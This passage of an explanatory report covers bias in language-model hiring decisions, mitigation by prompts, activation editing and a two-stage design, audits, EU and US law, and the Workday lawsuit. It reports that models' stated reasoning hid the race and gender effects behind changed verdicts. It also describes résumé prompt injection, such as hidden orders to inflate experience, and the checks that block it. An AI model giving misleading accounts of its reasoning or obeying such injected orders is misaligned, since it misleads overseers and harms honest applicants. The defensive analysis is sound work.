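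In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested such prompts on the company's model Claude 2. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about invented people, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or make a job offer. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts.

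Their discrimination score compares each group with a baseline, a White man aged 60:

score = average log(p / (1 − p)) for the group − average log(p / (1 − p)) for the baseline

Here p is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the baseline has a 50% chance of a "yes", a group with a score of 1 has a 73% chance. Without correction, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and all non-White groups, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when a name was the only cue.

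Two additions to the prompt worked especially well. One told the model that discrimination was illegal. The other told it that the personal details appeared because of a technical quirk and that it should decide as if they weren't there. Both reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. A model that answers "yes" to everyone would score zero, so the study also measured how much the prompts changed decisions overall. The correlation between decisions with and without the additions was about 0.92.

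Rewriting the questions in a different style changed the score by a similar amount, even without any mention of discrimination. Emotional language increased the bias and a formal bulleted list reduced it. The questions were also only a paragraph long, much shorter than a real application.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test with real résumés and four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models they tested. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

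The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only "yes" or "no". Letting the models reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was causing this, but removing it made little difference. The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

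The models in both studies now have successors, but newer evidence also counts against relying on prompts. In the PNAS study of 2026, asking six current models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, and in the experiment on reoffending, an anti-discrimination prompt had unpredictable effects. An employer can still add such an instruction, since doing so takes almost no effort, but has to measure its effect in the full prompt.

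### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the model's internal information about race and gender. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activations for texts about men and women differ, on average, in a consistent direction. The researchers found such directions with the invented questions of Tamkin and colleagues, then edited the activations as the model read real résumés:

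v′ = v − ((v · u) − b) · u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction that separates the two groups, and b is the midpoint between the groups' averages along it. If the average is 3 for men and −1 for women, the midpoint is 1, and résumés with values of 2.6 and −0.5 both move to 1. The edit doesn't change the information in other directions. It applies to every token in every layer, for race and gender together.

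This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of a historically Black college. Deleting a name would not have removed that cue. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used to measure general ability, fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Gemma 3.

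Editing requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a closed model has to depend on the developer to do it. The experiment covered only Black and White candidates and two genders, and its prompts typically had no detailed job description. It doesn't show whether editing would reduce bias against disabled candidates, which other audits have found. Editing also wouldn't necessarily stop a model from marking down career gaps, which can disadvantage women even if the model has no information about gender.

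Retraining on adjusted data is a third option, but in Li, Zhang and colleagues' comparison it did not make language models significantly fairer than discriminative models.

### A two-stage system

An employer can also give the language model a smaller job. In a two-stage system, the language model extracts facts into fixed fields and a discriminative model scores the fields. For the payroll job, it could work like this:

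1. Ordinary software extracts only the text that a person would see on the page.
2. The language model copies out the start and end date of each payroll job and any line that mentions a payroll certificate.
3. Software checks that the copied lines appear in the résumé and calculates the years of experience from the dates.
4. The logistic regression turns the years and the certificate into a probability.
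5. The recruiter sees the probability, the fields and the lines that support them.

Leaving the calculation of dates to ordinary software avoids a common mistake of models that answer without reasoning first.

Suppose an applicant with four years of experience and no certificate, whose probability is 0.31, adds text to their résumé ordering the model to rate them highly. The software doesn't pass hidden text to the model, and even a visible order would have little effect because the system has no field for a rating. The applicant would have to target a field that exists, for example by ordering the model to record 15 years of experience. If that worked, the score would be 0.3 × 15 − 2.0 = 2.5 and the probability 0.92. The check in step 3 blocks this order because the résumé contains no dates that add up to 15 years.

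An applicant can still deceive the system by writing false dates in visible text, but a recruiter can see this lie, unlike a hidden attack on the model, and a former employer can contradict it. Setting a maximum for the field would help only a little, because a false claim could raise this applicant's probability to 0.73 even if the system counted no more than 10 years.

Bias can also enter during extraction. Suppose the language model tends to overlook part-time work in women's résumés, and a woman with four years of experience and the certificate is credited with only three. Her probability falls from 0.60 to 0.52, so a cut-off of 0.55 would exclude her. An auditor who examined only the logistic regression would find nothing wrong, since it gives the same score to everyone with the same field values. To detect the bias, the auditor would need to have people fill in the fields by hand for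 a sample of résumés, and then compare the language model's errors across groups.

The system also discards anything without a field, such as an account of how an applicant rescued a failing payroll department. Like any discriminative model, it needs labelled past cases and can learn the prejudices in them. The employer should train and calibrate the regression on fields extracted the same way as in live use. A new version of the language model may make different mistakes, so the employer has to recheck the calibration after each update.

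The experiments described so far tested parts of this design but not the whole. Boosted trees helped limit a planted bias in Wu, Jiang and colleagues' group of agents, but the student records were already in fixed fields, so the experiment did not test extraction. Before assuming the two-stage system is fairer or more accurate, an employer would therefore have to compare it with a single model on the employer's own files.

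### Giving the recruiter something to correct

An employer could also have recruiters review a random sample of rejected files, so that they can catch the model's mistakes about low-ranked applicants. If 37 of the 370 rejected applicants are suitable, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. Recruiters should judge these files without seeing the score, because people tend to follow a recommendation when the candidates seem equally good.

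By interviewing some of these applicants and hiring those who do well, the employer also gets outcome data it would otherwise lack. Without such data, it can't tell whether its cut-off is right, and it risks shutting a group out of good jobs, as the models did in the hiring game with invented groups.

In this design, a language model could still read the full application, but it could only add files to the recruiter's pile. A successful injection would then take up a few minutes of the recruiter's time. An honest applicant could lose an interview as a result only if the added file also persuaded the recruiter, or if the recruiter had no time to read the extra files.

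### Testing the system an employer will use

An audit should use the employer's actual prompt, model version, settings and cut-off, and the employer should repeat it when any of these changes. Several biased models would have passed an audit that used only Karvonen and Marks's simple prompt. Tamkin and colleagues warn that doing well on their test is not enough to justify using a model in high-stakes decisions. A developer's benchmark score is even weaker evidence if the test, like BBQ, lets the model avoid choosing between people.

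The audit should examine each position separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in the total. A single position may have few applicants. Paired files help because the auditor can create as many as needed and only the pairs with different verdicts affect the result. Suppose an auditor tests 500 pairs. In 22 pairs only the man passes, and in 8 only the woman does. The gap is (22 − 8) / 500 = 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points.

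Testing many positions produces false alarms. If an employer tests 100 unbiased positions at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear biased by chance. The employer can retest any position that appears biased with new files before changing anything.

The test files should also include manipulated versions. For each honest résumé, the auditor can add an instruction to the model, a hidden list of skills or an invented qualification, or make the wording more persuasive, and then count how often the verdict improves. Verdicts can change by chance, so the auditor should run the honest version twice. If 12% of manipulated résumés move up a class but 4% of honest ones do so on a second run, the manipulation accounts for about 8 percentage points. The auditor should also record how many honest applicants each defence rejects in each group.

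### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and sets requirements for them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these uses include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The Act bans some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime. It distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer, such as an employer that uses it.

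The requirements cover each of the failures described above, but leave important questions open:

| Failure | Article | What the provider must do | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias from data | 10 | Look for biases in the data that could lead to illegal discrimination, and prevent and correct them | How large a difference between groups is acceptable |
| Automation bias | 14 | Enable reviewers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system | Whether awareness changes their decisions |
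| Feedback loops | 15 | In systems that keep learning after release, reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs | How this applies to a model that is retrained only occasionally |
| Adversarial inputs | 15 | Where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause mistakes | Whether a false qualification counts as such an input |

To find bias, a company may need to process data on applicants' race or health, which EU law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended an exception for this purpose, previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, to deployers and to other AI systems. A company can use the exception only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The exception doesn't oblige the newly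 included companies to look for bias.

Article 14 names automation bias, which it describes as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, particularly when people use it as advice (*Article 14 human oversight*). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this unusual reference to a psychological tendency. In a European Commission experiment, a warning about discrimination made no difference, which gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

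Regulators could just check whether the provider has written suitable instructions, or they could measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist would miss a reviewer who knows about automation bias and still approves everything. An experiment could insert files with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

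aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* illustrates feedback loops with a biased hiring system whose outputs become training data for its next version. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary says that protection against adversarial inputs should suit the system's risks and context. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research. An instruction hidden in a résumé fits Article 15's description of adversarial inputs well. A visible lie fits it less well, because a model that relies on the lie may be working correctly.

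None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

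The main official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus mainly postponed them without fixing this.

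### Disparate impact in the United States

US employment law looks mainly at the results of a hiring practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a practice can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, which lawyers call disparate impact. A case has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice selects one group at a substantially lower rate.
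2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact.

The four-fifths ratio, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, helps with the first step, but courts also consider statistical significance. If an employer passes 5 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.60, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. If it passes 30% of 10,000 men and 25.2% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, but the gap is more than seven times its standard error. A court could therefore take the second case more seriously than the first.

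The second step is easier to meet if the employer has tested its model against outcomes. An employer with a discriminative model may be able to show that applicants with higher scores did better in the job. An employer that prompted a language model because it had no outcome data would find this harder, although it could try to show by other means that the model assesses relevant skills. The third step gives employers a reason to compare several models and designs and keep the results.

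Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex, even to correct a gap between groups. A prompt that tells the model to favour women could also count as intentional discrimination against men. Editing the model's activations may carry less legal risk because it makes the same correction to every file, but a court might still not accept it.

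In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Applicants can still sue, and states have their own laws. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case is against a software company rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026, a judge also allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif.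 Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse those classes and break up the age collective. Mills reports that the hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027.

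Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. It also says two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. One feature compares résumés with job advertisements, another measures how well an application fits a position, and the third finds past applicants.

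If the features work differently for each customer, an average over all of them could hide large gaps at some employers, as it did with pymetrics. Those differences would also make it harder for applicants to sue together, and few could afford to investigate a vendor's software on their own. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated. The legal test doesn't depend on the type of model, so a ruling against Workday would also matter to vendors of discriminative models.

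### Who is responsible for a general-purpose model

An employer can turn a general chatbot into a screening tool by writing a prompt. Under the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The employer would then have duties it may be unable to meet, such as examining training data that the developer keeps secret. The Act relaxes the data rules for systems developed without training a model, but it is unclear how far this helps a company that only prompts a model someone else has trained.

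The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, describing known limitations and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A developer that prohibits résumé screening in its terms could therefore withhold this help from an employer that uses the system for it anyway. A separate rule requires companies that supply a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. The two rules may conflict when a developer sells access to a model but prohibits the high-risk use.

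A screening tool already on the market before December 2027 has to comply if the vendor later makes a significant change to its design. The Omnibus doesn't mention replacing the underlying language model with a newer version. A good reason to count this as significant is that a new model can change who gets an interview even when the interface and the prompt stay the same.

General-purpose models have their own rules, including cybersecurity duties for the most capable ones, and Nolte et al. found legal problems in those rules too. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption of compliance as standards would.

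US law has not settled the developer's role either. The theory that Workday acted as an agent depends on its close involvement in employers' hiring. A company that only supplies the language model inside such a product is further removed from the hiring, so a ruling on Workday would not necessarily apply to it.
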